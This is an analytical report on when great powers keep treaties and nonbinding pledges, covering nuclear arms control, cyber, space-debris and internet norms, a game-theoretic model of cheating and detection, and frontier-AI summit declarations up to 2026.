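Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect on average. Among these, provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed promise of making treaties more effective.

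Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. The team suggests that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal process does. An equally possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing course, the problem Downs and colleagues identified.

The study has serious limits as evidence about great powers. It covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out the American-Russian nuclear treaties, where inspections are most intrusive. It included no nonbinding agreements for comparison. A Z-statistic also grows with the amount of data, so a tiny effect in a huge dataset can look stronger than a large effect in a small one. The absence of a measurable effect does not prove a treaty did nothing, especially in security, where good data are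 scarce.

The finding on oversight seems to contradict Raustiala, who thinks regular review made the North Sea pledges work, but the two may be describing different kinds of oversight. Under many treaties, governments only report on themselves, as they do for biological weapons, whereas North Sea ministers compared each country's cuts with a numerical target.

### Governments choose the form

Governments don't choose at random whether to make an agreement binding, which weakens all these comparisons. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, notes that nearly all studies of treaties face this problem and that the statistical corrections for it are highly imperfect. Governments make treaties because they want something, so it is hard to tell whether the treaty or the wish behind it changed their behavior.

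Great powers choose between binding and nonbinding agreements to suit their own interests, as Russia did when it proposed a binding cyber treaty. The United States avoided one because it thought it was ahead and wanted to keep its freedom of action, according to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject. The lack of a treaty therefore reflects a disagreement over how much states should commit to, and giving the same norms legal force would not have settled it.

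Simmons cites research showing that American presidents usually choose treaties for high-value agreements, because winning the Senate's consent is difficult and so signals that the country intends to comply. Treaties may therefore have a better record partly because the governments that sign them are more committed.

### Five nuclear commitments

Nuclear arms control allows a closer comparison, because the same few governments have used both forms for similar weapons.

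| Commitment | Form | Outside checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Inspections until 2001 | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the United States left in 2019, alleging a Russian breach |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Parallel statements | None | The United States carried out its pledges; Russia made large cuts that nobody could confirm |
| Halt to nuclear test explosions, 1990s | National pledges, plus a treaty not in force | Worldwide sensors | None of the three had declared a test between 1996 and early 2026 |
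| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Inspections until 2020 | Both sides met the limits; Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Nonbinding, in the American view | Inspections in Iran | Iran kept the main limits until 2019; the United States left in 2018 |

### Missiles under treaty, warheads under pledge

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Each side inspected the other's bases and factories until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended.

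In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later said that Russia had deployed it. Russia answered that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometers, and that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The NATO allies endorsed the American finding. The breach is likely but not proven, because much of the evidence is secret and the inspections that could have settled the matter had ended.

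The United States gave the required six months' notice and left the treaty in August 2019. Within three weeks it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. China had never joined and had built a large force of such missiles, which gave Washington a reason to leave apart from Russian cheating. Putin then promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first. Russia dropped that nonbinding promise in August 2025.

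The pledges on tactical nuclear weapons, meaning short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, were made without a signed agreement and came about much faster than the INF Treaty, which took six years to negotiate. George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

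The United States said by July 1992 that it had completed its withdrawals. Moscow brought the Soviet Union's tactical warheads back to Russia and destroyed many of them. But the pledges included no inspections or exchange of data, and estimates of the original Soviet arsenal range from about 15,000 to more than 20,000 warheads. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia kept nuclear warheads for its ground forces, contrary to Yeltsin's promise. Outsiders now estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads.

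These pledges removed more warheads than most treaties have. But they changed behavior less than the size of the cuts would suggest, because both sides had their own reasons to act. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments feared losing control of small, portable weapons scattered across its republics. American commanders had little use left for nuclear artillery in Europe after the Warsaw Pact collapsed. The American pledge on ships may now be harder to keep, because Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy.

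### Inspectors that a government can shut out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, while the United States was arming Ukraine against it. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. By early 2025 the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, and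 thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it at times during 2024.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement. That month, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

The limit of 1,550 warheads thus remained after inspections stopped and, at least in Russia's statements, after the treaty ended. Without inspections, each side could learn less about the other's arsenal, but Russia seems to have stayed near the limit at each stage. This suggests that legal force was not the main restraint, though perhaps neither country could add many warheads quickly or saw much reason to.

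The halt to nuclear test explosions has lasted longer than some binding treaties, despite its weaker legal basis. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and each then declared a moratorium. Russia, the United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signing a treaty carries a duty not to defeat its purpose, so the moratoriums are not purely voluntary, but no government can demand an inspection under the treaty until it takes effect.

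The treaty organization's network of seismic and other sensors already works, however, and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Russia could end inspections under New START by refusing them, but no great power can stop sensors in other countries from recording a sizable explosion. A government that tests can also expect its rivals to follow. This would hurt the United States in particular, which has carried out more than a thousand tests, because a general return to testing would help China catch up from about 45.

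The current disputes concern very small explosions, which are harder to detect. American officials have accused Russia of such tests since 2019. In February 2026 they accused China of conducting one in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty organization said its sensors had recorded two tiny seismic events on the day of the alleged test, too weak for it to determine the cause. In October 2025 Trump had ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for testing. The moratorium was therefore intact but under strain in early 2026.

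### Good inspections and an American exit

Under the 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran cut its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted exceptionally close monitoring. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits, though it slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

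The inspectors could detect Iranian cheating, but it was the United States that left the deal, and it did so openly. Iran could retaliate only by resuming enrichment, which exposed it to more sanctions and eventually to attack, so the threat did not deter Washington. The deal also required much of Iran and comparatively little of the United States, which mainly had to refrain from imposing sanctions.

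Making the Iran nuclear deal a treaty would have delayed the US exit by some months at most. A president could drop the nonbinding deal with a signature, but presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate, as Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump with the INF Treaty. The Senate would not have approved a treaty anyway, because that would have taken 67 votes and 58 senators voted in September 2015 to advance a resolution against the deal, so the realistic alternative was no deal.

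### What legal form adds

Binding treaties do have some advantages. Simmons describes surveys in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy once they learned it violated international law, though it is uncertain how much such opinions influence governments. A treaty also usually sets a notice period for withdrawal, which gives the other side time to bargain or prepare. Binding law can also support a nonbinding deal, as in Iran, where inspectors were already present under a safeguards agreement required by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

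These advantages matter much less than inspections and each side's power to respond. Simmons describes agreements between states as self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies as long as it gains more from the agreement than from ending it. Trade treaties fit this description well because a country that cheats can lose access to its partners' markets, which may be why they stood out among the 53 treaties. The INF Treaty fit it until Russia wanted missiles that the treaty banned and the United States wanted to match China's missiles.

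The nuclear cases cannot fully isolate the effect of legal form, because no binding agreement can be compared with a nonbinding one that had the same depth and inspections. They also provide much more evidence about Washington and Moscow than about Beijing. China was not a party to the INF Treaty or New START, and it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear arsenal in any form.

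## What predicted whether a pledge was kept?

The great powers mostly kept pledges that limited companies or civilian agencies, and broke most of those that limited their armed forces, spies or censors. They also broke all three pledges that required a great power to give up something it was already doing on a large scale. Visibility mattered less than one might expect, since China and Russia both blew up satellites, which is about the most conspicuous breach possible.

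### Why a state would keep a promise nobody can enforce

In a coordination problem, governments may argue over which rule to adopt, but once they have one, each does better by following it than by acting alone. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) gives as examples the rules for international bank transfers, emergencies at sea and notification of nuclear accidents. The guideline on retiring geostationary satellites is close to a coordination problem.

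Most security pledges look more like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each would do best by cheating while the other holds back. Such a pledge lasts only if cheating hurts the cheater later.

The most direct penalty for breaking a pledge is reciprocity, in which the other side stops holding back too. The victim can also retaliate in an unrelated area, for instance by imposing sanctions or breaking off other talks. Downs counts every threat of this kind as enforcement, even if the agreement never mentions it, so by this definition a nonbinding pledge can have strong enforcement and a treaty can have none. A cheater may also damage its reputation, so that governments it never harmed trust it less in later negotiations.

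Leaders may also dislike making promises they expect to break. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) presented a hypothetical trade agreement to 95 American policy elites, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials, with an average of 22 years' experience. The experiment independently varied whether the United States had an even chance of later defaulting and whether the agreement had formal penalties. Respondents were less willing to join when there was that risk of default, and penalties did not change this reluctance. More patient respondents were the most cautious. The experiment did not include Russian or Chinese officials, and respondents faced no consequences for their answers. But if real leaders behave this way, they avoid pledges that are hard to keep even when nobody could punish them for failing, which would help explain why so many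 of the pledges on record were easy to keep.

### When holding back pays

A simple model of repeated dealings between two rivals shows how these factors interact. In each period, each state either holds back or cheats. A state gets R if both hold back, P if both cheat, and T if it cheats while the other holds back, where T > R > P. The weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If a state cheats, the other catches it with probability q, and once it is caught, both cheat forever.

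Cheating once brings an immediate gain of T − R. If the other side catches it, the cheater then loses R − P in every later period. Losing one unit in every later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The expected loss from cheating is therefore q × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). Holding back pays when that loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the condition:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

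*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of cooperation in labor markets and AI governance, proves this condition for any number of players. It also proves that if a cheater can always secure at least P and this response can't sustain full restraint, no other response based on public information can.

Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. A state that cheats gains 2 now and, if caught, loses 2 in every later period. If δ is 0.9, the discounted later losses add up to 18, so a one in nine chance of detection (q ≈ 0.11) is enough to deter cheating. If δ is 0.5, they add up to 2, so detection has to be certain. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating.

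A larger T can represent a deeper pledge, because keeping it means giving up more. The table shows the lowest q that deters cheating when R and P stay the same.

| Weight on the future (δ) | Cheating gains 2 (T = 5) | Cheating gains 6 (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | Nothing is enough |
| 0.5 | 1 | Nothing is enough |

Delay matters as well. If detection is certain but slow, with T at 5 and δ at 0.9, a state gains from cheating only if it can do so for at least seven periods before the other side responds. Attribution of cyberattacks is often slow, as it was with the American indictment over the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

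*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends this reasoning to a pause in AI development, where a secret breach could give one side a decisive lead. The less time a country has to respond to a breach, the more monitoring it needs, and the agreement fails once that monitoring costs more than either side gains from the pause. In Gan's illustrative example, an agreement can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible from the start.

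### What the model leaves out

The condition assumes no false alarms. In practice, governments often have to decide on uncertain evidence, and Downs points out that answering every apparent violation in kind can start a spiral of retaliation over a violation that never happened. Waiting for stronger evidence and then punishing harder is a better strategy, but it is politically awkward because a leader who waits appears to be ignoring cheating.

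Threats of endless punishment are not believable either. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, find few if any cases in which states answered a violation by ending an agreement and refusing ever to make a similar one. Because punishment hurts both sides, both eventually gain by negotiating again, and a state that expects this has less to fear from getting caught. Governments may even prefer mild penalties, because each expects to need an occasional breach. Downs argues that enforcement of the postwar trade rules was weak because politicians wanted free trade most of the time but also wanted room to protect an industry in a recession.

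The model treats a state as a single player, although the Chinese army hackers who stole for private profit after work were not carrying out national strategy. It also leaves out punishments from outside the game, such as sanctions, and what monitoring reveals about the monitored state. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this last problem as the main obstacle to arms control, because monitoring has to show enough to prove compliance without endangering the state's security.

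Even when the condition holds, mutual cheating remains stable, because a state that expects its rival to cheat has no reason to hold back. Nobody has measured q or δ for any of the pledges examined here. The condition is useful mainly as a guide to what to look for: how tempting a breach is, how likely others are to discover it and how quickly, and how they will respond.

### Seventeen pledges compared

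Shelton's introduction to *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), a large study of nonbinding norms, lists four factors that the study's leaders expected to affect compliance: the institutional setting, regional diversity, the type of obligation, and how general or specific the norm is. These mostly describe the agreement and its surroundings, while the table below focuses on what a state gives up by keeping a pledge and what its rivals can see and do.

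The codes are original to this comparison. They rest on the histories told above, and another reader could fairly change several of them.

Depth compares the pledge with what the state was already doing when it accepted. Detection is quick if outsiders can use public evidence to see a breach and tell who is responsible, which takes days for a missile test and about a year for an abandoned satellite. It is slow if that takes intelligence work or a defector. "Security" covers armed forces, intelligence services, police and censors, and "civilian" covers other government agencies. The penalty column records whether a state had reason to fear a specific punishment. Relations are those between the United States and the other two powers when they accepted the pledge, or when the United States accepted it, if it acted alone.

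| Pledge | Depth | Detection | Who must comply | Penalty | In domestic law | Relations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare critical infrastructure (2015) | Low | Slow | Security | Weak | No | Mixed | Russia broke it; American breach arguable |
| Spare emergency response teams (2015) | Low | Slow | Security | Weak | No | Mixed | No known breach |
| Keep harmful functions out of products (2015) | Medium | Slow | Security | Weak | No | Mixed | Russia broke it; American and Chinese breaches arguable |
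| Stop wrongful cyber acts from own territory (2015) | Low | Slow | Security | Weak | No | Mixed | Russian breach arguable |
| No hacking for commercial gain (2015) | High for China | Slow | Security | Credible at first | No | Mixed | China broke it after a lull |
| File yearly biological declarations (1986) | Low | Quick | Civilian | None | No | Mixed | All three kept it |
| Make those declarations complete and true (1986) | High for a state with a secret program | Slow | Security | None | No | Mixed | Soviet Union broke it; United States left out projects |
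| Retire geostationary satellites (2002) | Medium | Quick | Mostly companies | Weak | Partly | Good | Operators worldwide mostly kept it |
| Clear satellites from low orbit (2002) | Low if small, medium if large | Quick | Mostly companies | Weak | Partly | Good | Small ones mostly complied, just over half of the heaviest did |
| Clear rocket stages from low orbit (2002) | Medium | Quick | Companies, many state-owned | None | Partly | Good | China often broke it |
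| Create no long-lived fragments on purpose (2002) | Low | Quick | Security | None | No | Good | China and Russia broke it |
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests (2022) | Low | Quick | Security | None | No | Poor | United States kept it; others never joined |
| Share the running of the internet (2005) | Low | Quick | Civilian | None | No | Good | Russia and China reinterpreted it |
| No unlawful blocking or shutdowns (2005, 2016) | High for China | Quick | Security | None | No | Mixed | Russia and China broke it |
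| Hand over the domain name system (2014) | Medium | Quick | Civilian | None | By contract | Mixed | United States kept it |
| No duties on downloads (1998) | Low | Quick | Civilian | None | No | Good | All three kept it until it expired |
| Support internet freedom in a coalition (2011) | Low | Quick | Civilian | None | No | Good | United States left; others never joined |

Six of the nine pledges that restrict security services were clearly broken by at least one great power. Of the other eight pledges, only the one on rocket stages was clearly broken by a great power, although many heavy satellites also stay in orbit too long.

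Depth explains the three worst records but not every failure. Two of the nine shallow pledges also failed, the ones on critical infrastructure and satellite fragments. Neither required any change in behavior when the great powers accepted it, since Russia was not known to have blacked out a foreign grid and nobody had shot down a satellite for years. The incentive to break them grew later, as Russia fought Ukraine and China built an anti-satellite weapon it wanted to test. A shallow pledge can therefore become deep within a few years, and a measure of depth taken at the start will miss this.

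### Companies and armed forces under one set of guidelines

The debris guidelines offer the clearest comparison between military and commercial conduct, because the text, legal form and satellite tracking are the same for both. Operators of geostationary satellites mostly follow the guidelines, but two of the three satellite shootdowns by great powers since 2002 violated them.

Three cases are far too few for a percentage that could be compared with the operators' rate, and armed forces almost always refrain from blowing up satellites. But a company protects its own business by cleaning up, while a government that tests a weapon gets a demonstration it wants and shares the harm from the fragments with everyone who uses space.

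Civilian control is not enough to ensure that a pledge is kept, since China leaves many rocket stages in high orbits after civilian launches. Compliance seems to depend on whether the person deciding also bears the harm. A dead satellite in a crowded geostationary position mainly threatens its owner and a few neighbors, whereas an old rocket stage in low orbit poses a small risk to each of hundreds of operators. Downs notes that nobody can exclude a cheater from a shared benefit like clean orbits, and that each state has less reason to punish cheating as the number of members grows.

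On this reading, security services break pledges so often because the pledges that bind them are hardly ever close to coordination problems.

### Filing a declaration and filing a true one

The biological declarations are the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same governments fill in the same forms under the same text, with no penalty for a missing or false declaration. The great powers have filed reliably, but the Soviet Union and the United States both left out secret work.

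Members can see at once who has filed a return, while a false return may go undetected for years. Telling the truth is also a greater burden than doing the paperwork. Both differences would make members more likely to file than to be truthful, so the comparison cannot show which one matters more.

The American omissions offer a little evidence. Washington maintained that its projects were legal, so declaring them fully would not have meant admitting a violation, as it would have for Moscow. It still kept them secret, probably because it did not want to reveal what it was studying and where its defenses were weak. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem.

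Poor detection is thus partly a choice governments make. They readily agree to fill out forms that nobody checks, but resist the inspections that would make the forms informative. In some rows of the table, slow detection is a result of states wanting to keep the option of cheating, or at least of keeping secrets, rather than a separate cause of breaches.

Great powers were no more likely to keep pledges that bound security services when violations were easy to detect, either. They broke four of the six that were hard to check and two of the three that were easy to check. Anyone can notice a mobile network shutdown across a Russian region, for example. In the model, detection deters violations only because the other side then stops cooperating. No government responded to Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test with a test of its own, which would have scattered more debris among the responder's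 own satellites. Nuclear testing is different because a rival can respond with its own test.

### Hacking before and after a threat of sanctions

The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking is the only one of the seventeen that a great power accepted under a specific threat. Chinese break-ins fell around the time of the first American indictments and again as the threat of sanctions grew, which supports the view that punishment matters.

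China kept the pledge for a while after the threat faded, then broke it. In the model's terms, the threat had made getting caught worse for China, and the pledge alone was not enough to restrain it for long. But the Chinese army's reorganization of its hackers could have produced a similar pattern of hacking. A better test would compare Chinese hacking of the United States with Chinese hacking of countries that had made no such threat.

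Downs and two colleagues offer broader evidence that enforcement and depth go together. They read fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only nonbinding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The researchers scored each agreement on enforcement and on depth, measured by how much members' behavior had changed since signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

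This result is easy to overstate because the researchers assumed that, without the agreement, members would have kept behaving as they did when they signed. Any improvement already under way therefore counted as depth. Hafner-Burton and colleagues add that states may choose strong enforcement and deep commitments for the same reason, such as high stakes, in which case neither causes the other. Downs calls the depth measure crude and the data a "small first step".

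The seventeen pledges still fit the correlation. Three were deep for at least one great power, and all three lacked lasting enforcement and failed. The best counterexample from outside the table is the set of North Sea pollution pledges that Raustiala describes.

States rarely punish each other for breaches, but Downs notes that a successful threat never has to be carried out, so rare punishment could mean either that enforcement doesn't matter or that it works. This ambiguity is largely absent for the pledges examined here, because breaches happened openly and the penalties were still light. Russia faced indictments, expulsions and sanctions over its hacking, but none was large enough to stop it.

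### Domestic law and relations between rivals

Codification helps mainly because it brings in someone who can punish violations, as the American fine against Dish shows. A nonbinding text can also acquire legal effects without a new law, because courts and officials may use it to interpret binding rules, as *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) points out. But in the table, codification appears almost entirely in satellite disposal, so its effect cannot be separated from that field's other advantages. Codification also does little if the state owns the companies and does not enforce the rule, as may be the case with China's rocket stages.

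When the United States handed over control of the domain name system, private contracts served the same purpose as codification, because restoring government control would have required a new political fight. Inertia had kept the system under American control for years, and after 2016 it made the promise to give up that control harder to break.

Relations between the great powers predict less than one might expect. The United States and Russia have kept their moratoriums on nuclear test explosions during the war in Ukraine, while China destroyed its weather satellite in 2007, when its relations with Washington were fairly good. An article in War on the Rocks, an American site on defense and strategy, likewise concludes that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer times. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make agreements possible.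 In this account, states that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. The second pattern fits events in 1992, when a new Russian government admitted the Soviet weapons program and agreed to foreign visits.

Relations between great powers seem to affect their cooperation around a pledge more than whether they show the restraint they promised. After invading Ukraine, Russia stopped helping against ransomware gangs and refused nuclear inspections, but said it would stay within the warhead limits. When relations worsen, countries therefore tend to lose the means of checking compliance first.

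### What reputation added

Many scholars think reputation is the main reason states keep agreements without enforcement. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, gives a simple account of how this could work. Other governments estimate how large a sacrifice a state will make to keep its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to make larger sacrifices than one with a bad reputation, and they revise their estimate only if the state surprises them.

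A state's reputation doesn't improve when it keeps an easy promise, or suffer when it breaks one that everyone expected it to break, because neither reveals anything new. Keeping the pledge on download duties could hardly have improved anyone's reputation, and few governments can have thought less of China for continuing to block websites after 2005. The American handover of 2016 was more informative, because the United States had missed its own earlier deadline and influential senators wanted it to miss another.

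Downs and Jones argue that states have several reputations. A breach should lower trust only in agreements that depend on similar costs and that the cheater values the same or less. They give the example of the United States, which was behind on its UN dues while it paid its NATO bills. Officials in each organization judged it by how it treated that organization. They also predict that states will break the agreements they value least, and that breaches against small states will damage a cheater's reputation less than breaches against large ones.

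The record fits this view fairly well. Less than four months after charging Russian officers over the Ukrainian blackouts, the United States extended New START with Russia for five years. Washington evidently did not think that breaking a cyber norm meant Russia would cheat on warheads, and it could also expect inspections to resume after the pandemic. None of the seventeen pledges' histories clearly shows a government refusing an unrelated agreement because of one of these breaches.

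Punishment in another field can be mistaken for lost reputation. Downs and Jones suggest a way to distinguish them. A government that distrusts a cheater pulls back where it would suffer most from another breach, while a government trying to coerce the cheater applies pressure where the cheater is most vulnerable. American tariffs over Chinese technology theft were coercion, because the United States was using access to its market as leverage.

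Guzman replies that a state's reputation can vary by field and still matter. A state with a good reputation in trade and a bad one on the environment has a reason to protect the first. That is right, but it gives little reason to expect great powers to keep pledges on cyberattacks or biological weapons. They already distrust each other's word in those fields, so another breach does little further damage to a state's reputation, and an unbroken record is hard to prove.

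### How much seventeen pledges can prove

The seventeen pledges overlap too much to count as independent cases. They come from only three governments, and four are from one UN report on cyberspace and another four from one set of debris guidelines. All six pledges with slow detection bind security services, so the table has no evidence on whether civilian pledges are kept when breaches are hard to detect. Only one pledge came with a specific threat. With so little data, no statistical method could reliably separate the effects of six predictors.

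Whoever assigns the codes already knows the outcomes, which may bias the judgments about depth in particular. Coding some pledges differently would weaken the pattern, while other changes would strengthen it. For example, counting China's state-owned launch companies as part of its security apparatus would leave no clear breach by a great power among the remaining civilian and commercial pledges. Giving each pledge a single code also leaves out a lot of detail. The row on running the internet, for instance, omits the promise of "enhanced cooperation", on which governments never agreed.

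Undiscovered breaches are most likely in secret programs, so the gap in compliance between security services and everyone else is probably wider than it looks.

China and Russia never accepted the American moratorium on anti-satellite tests, and no great power has offered to stop placing dormant malware in foreign power grids. There is therefore no evidence of whether great powers would have kept the pledges that would have restricted them most.

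## What have governments and companies promised about frontier AI, and what have they done?

Most government pledges on frontier AI are even shallower than the seventeen older ones. Between 2023 and 2026, governments endorsed declarations at four summits, and the United States and China made statements of their own about AI in war. Only one of these texts set a deadline for anything specific, and governments missed it. Companies promised more, and most of the leading Western ones published the safety policies they had promised, but several later made those policies easier to depart from.

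| Pledge | United States | China | Russia | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Having no shared risk thresholds by the next summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Fielding AI weapons without legal review or testing |
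| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not a party | Letting software decide to launch |
| Channel for AI incidents, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not a party | Keeping quiet about a serious incident |
| Humans in major military decisions, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by the American account | Not a party | Unclear |

### Declarations from four summits

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China joined, but Russia did not. The governments made much vaguer commitments, resolving to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks and to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. They gave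 companies the main responsibility for testing and only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

A government could break this pledge only by refusing nearly all cooperation, and some cooperation did follow. A written statement to the UK Parliament lists a new AI Safety Institute and a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the summit's results. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, advised on the report, which came out in January 2025. The American government withheld its support from the second edition a year later, according to *Time* magazine. Several countries' safety institutes formed a network in November 2024, but China was not a member.

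The Seoul summit of May 2024 was the one that set a date for proposals on severe AI risks. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union first endorsed a general text, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they aimed to agree on shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, for example by helping someone acquire biological weapons. The law firm Freshfields reports that they meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China did not join the ministers' statement, which Britain announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

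The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

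The statement would have required nothing of either country, so the refusals were about its message. That December, Russia similarly disowned three paragraphs of the UN's review of internet governance.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is the only one of the four that all three great powers endorsed. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, China and Russia among the signatories. The reported total varies by source and date. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organizations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later figure of 91 endorsers.

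The New Delhi Declaration won wide support partly because it contains no concrete commitments. It sets out broad aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI more widely, and mentions voluntary projects, such as pooling research capacity. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The United States signed the declaration a year after refusing to sign the Paris text, though its policy on AI regulation had not moved closer to the other signatories' in that time.

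### Military AI and nuclear weapons

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, endorsing states should review the legality of AI weapons, test them for their intended uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

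The pledge required little change from the United States. The Pentagon already had a directive requiring legal review, testing and senior approval for many autonomous weapons, which it had updated a month before the launch. Outsiders could not easily detect a breach, because armed forces keep most weapons reviews and test results secret. The first version of the declaration called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that line before most countries signed.

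The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the texts produced by a parallel series of summits on military AI. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the more detailed text of the second, in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, but neither the United States nor China did.

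When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this publicly before. The United States had, in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which went further by also keeping humans involved in the steps that inform a president's decision.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to launch, so it would not stop either country from using AI to interpret early-warning data or recommend targets, although a mistaken warning is one of the most likely ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Nobody outside the two governments can check even this narrow pledge, because that would mean inspecting their command systems. There is no evidence that either country has broken it, and leaders have little reason to, because a machine that could launch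 on its own would take the decision away from them. In December 2024 Congress wrote a related policy statement into American law, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

Russia has made no comparable pledge with the United States. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, though in most accounts a human crew takes the last step.

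### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but agreed on nothing specific. Talks resumed around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, at a time when Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

As with the 2015 hacking pledge, each government published its own account. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue was to meet by November. China's one-page statement also mentioned the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An earlier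 Chinese account of the talks said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

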